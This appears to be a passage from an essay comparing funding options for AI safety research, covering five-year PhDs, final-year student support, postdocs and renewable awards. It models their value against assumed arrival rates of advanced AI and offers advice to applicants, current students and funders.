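A funder that makes five-year awards in 2027 is partly betting that the last three years will still matter. The table uses the earlier estimate of $675,000 for five years at MIT to compare that bet with shorter ones, and assumes all the work starts in autumn 2027. The postdoctoral figure is based on the Future of Life Institute's rate of $90,000 a year for stipend and research costs, and excludes any overhead or benefits a university might charge.

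| What $675,000 buys | Total years of work | Expected years before arrival at h = 0.1 | Expected years before arrival at h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One five-year PhD | 5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Final-year support for five PhD students | 5 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| One-year postdoctoral posts | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.5 |

Postdoctoral posts look best because the researchers can start immediately and the funder doesn't pay tuition. They also help people who finish a PhD in another field and want to move into safety. However, they depend on a supply of people with doctorates, and the Future of Life Institute's postdoctoral scheme has stayed very small. A funder might struggle to spend much more money well this way.

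Support for final-year students also produces results quickly. It could free a student from teaching or pay for experiments that would make a thesis more useful. But most of these students would graduate anyway and have little time to change topic, so the support may add much less research than the full year in the table. The best candidates are probably students who have an important result almost ready and a specific obstacle that money can remove.

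A one-year renewable award lets a funder change its plans. If the funder paid MIT's costs at the start of each year and stopped when advanced AI arrived, it would expect to spend about $558,000 per student at an arrival rate of 0.1 per year and $405,000 at 0.3, instead of $675,000 for all five years. The saving is useful only if the funder can still do something worthwhile with the money.

An award that must be renewed each year puts the risk on students. A student who fears losing their income every spring may choose a low-risk project or return to a professor's grant. A fair compromise would be for the funder to guarantee two years, expect to renew for the rest, and give at least a year's notice before stopping. The funder should also say in advance what would lead it to stop, so that students don't have to guess how its forecasts are changing.

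Where students already have funding, paying for professors' time may be a better use of money. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that $60,000 a year frees a professor from enough teaching to supervise two more students on safety topics. Each extra year of supervised research per student would then cost $30,000, less than a quarter of the cost of a full year's support at MIT. This works only if the professor knows the subject and spends the freed time on those students.

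Five-year awards can still change a student's career at the start, before the student has chosen an advisor or topic, which is an advantage the table leaves out. In the earlier example, an additional safety PhD cost as little as $523,000. At a rate of 0.3, that becomes about $2.3 million for each one finished before advanced AI, not counting savings from awards that end early. This is a lot to pay for the degree alone, so most of the value has to come from the research done during the PhD.

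### Applicants, current students and funders face different choices

People applying in December 2026 can wait to decide whether to do a PhD until the deadline for accepting a place, usually in April. Applying takes some time and money, but by April they will know which advisors want them and will have seen several more months of AI progress. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues for applying without taking a strong position on whether to accept. Because the Future of Life Institute's fellowships are paused, applicants should also check whether their university's funding allows safety research.

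The best reason to accept a PhD offer would be an advisor who can help the student produce useful safety research within two years. A student should be more cautious if the plan depends on three years of preparation or a professorship in the mid-2030s. Someone with a good job offer in safety could take the job and apply again later, or ask whether the university would hold the place for a year. Someone without such an offer gives up less by starting the PhD.

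Current students have already spent part of the time a PhD takes, so they should compare only the time they have left with their other options. A student with two years remaining in autumn 2027 has an 82% chance of finishing before advanced AI at a rate of 0.1 a year and a 55% chance at 0.3, much better than a new student's chances. Finishing will often make sense if the remaining chapters are useful or the advisor allows a change of topic.

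Students in the first or second year have more reason to reconsider. They could do the most important experiment now instead of saving it for the end of the thesis, or ask for a term away to work at a company or government institute. The time away would let them find out, without giving up the degree, whether they are more useful there. Foreign students need to check their visa conditions before agreeing to a placement.

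A funder can divide its money to prepare for several possible arrival dates of advanced AI, which a student can't do with one career. It could support postdocs and final-year students for results in the next two years, and a smaller number of new PhD students in case advanced AI takes longer. The balance should change as the evidence does, but existing students shouldn't lose their income because one forecast changed.

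Funders can also make a long award more flexible by letting fellows pause it for a year of urgent safety work, or keep their research budget while visiting another laboratory. A fellow who leaves permanently after two productive years shouldn't automatically count as a failure. If funders penalize leaving, students lose one of their main protections against choosing a five-year degree at the wrong time.
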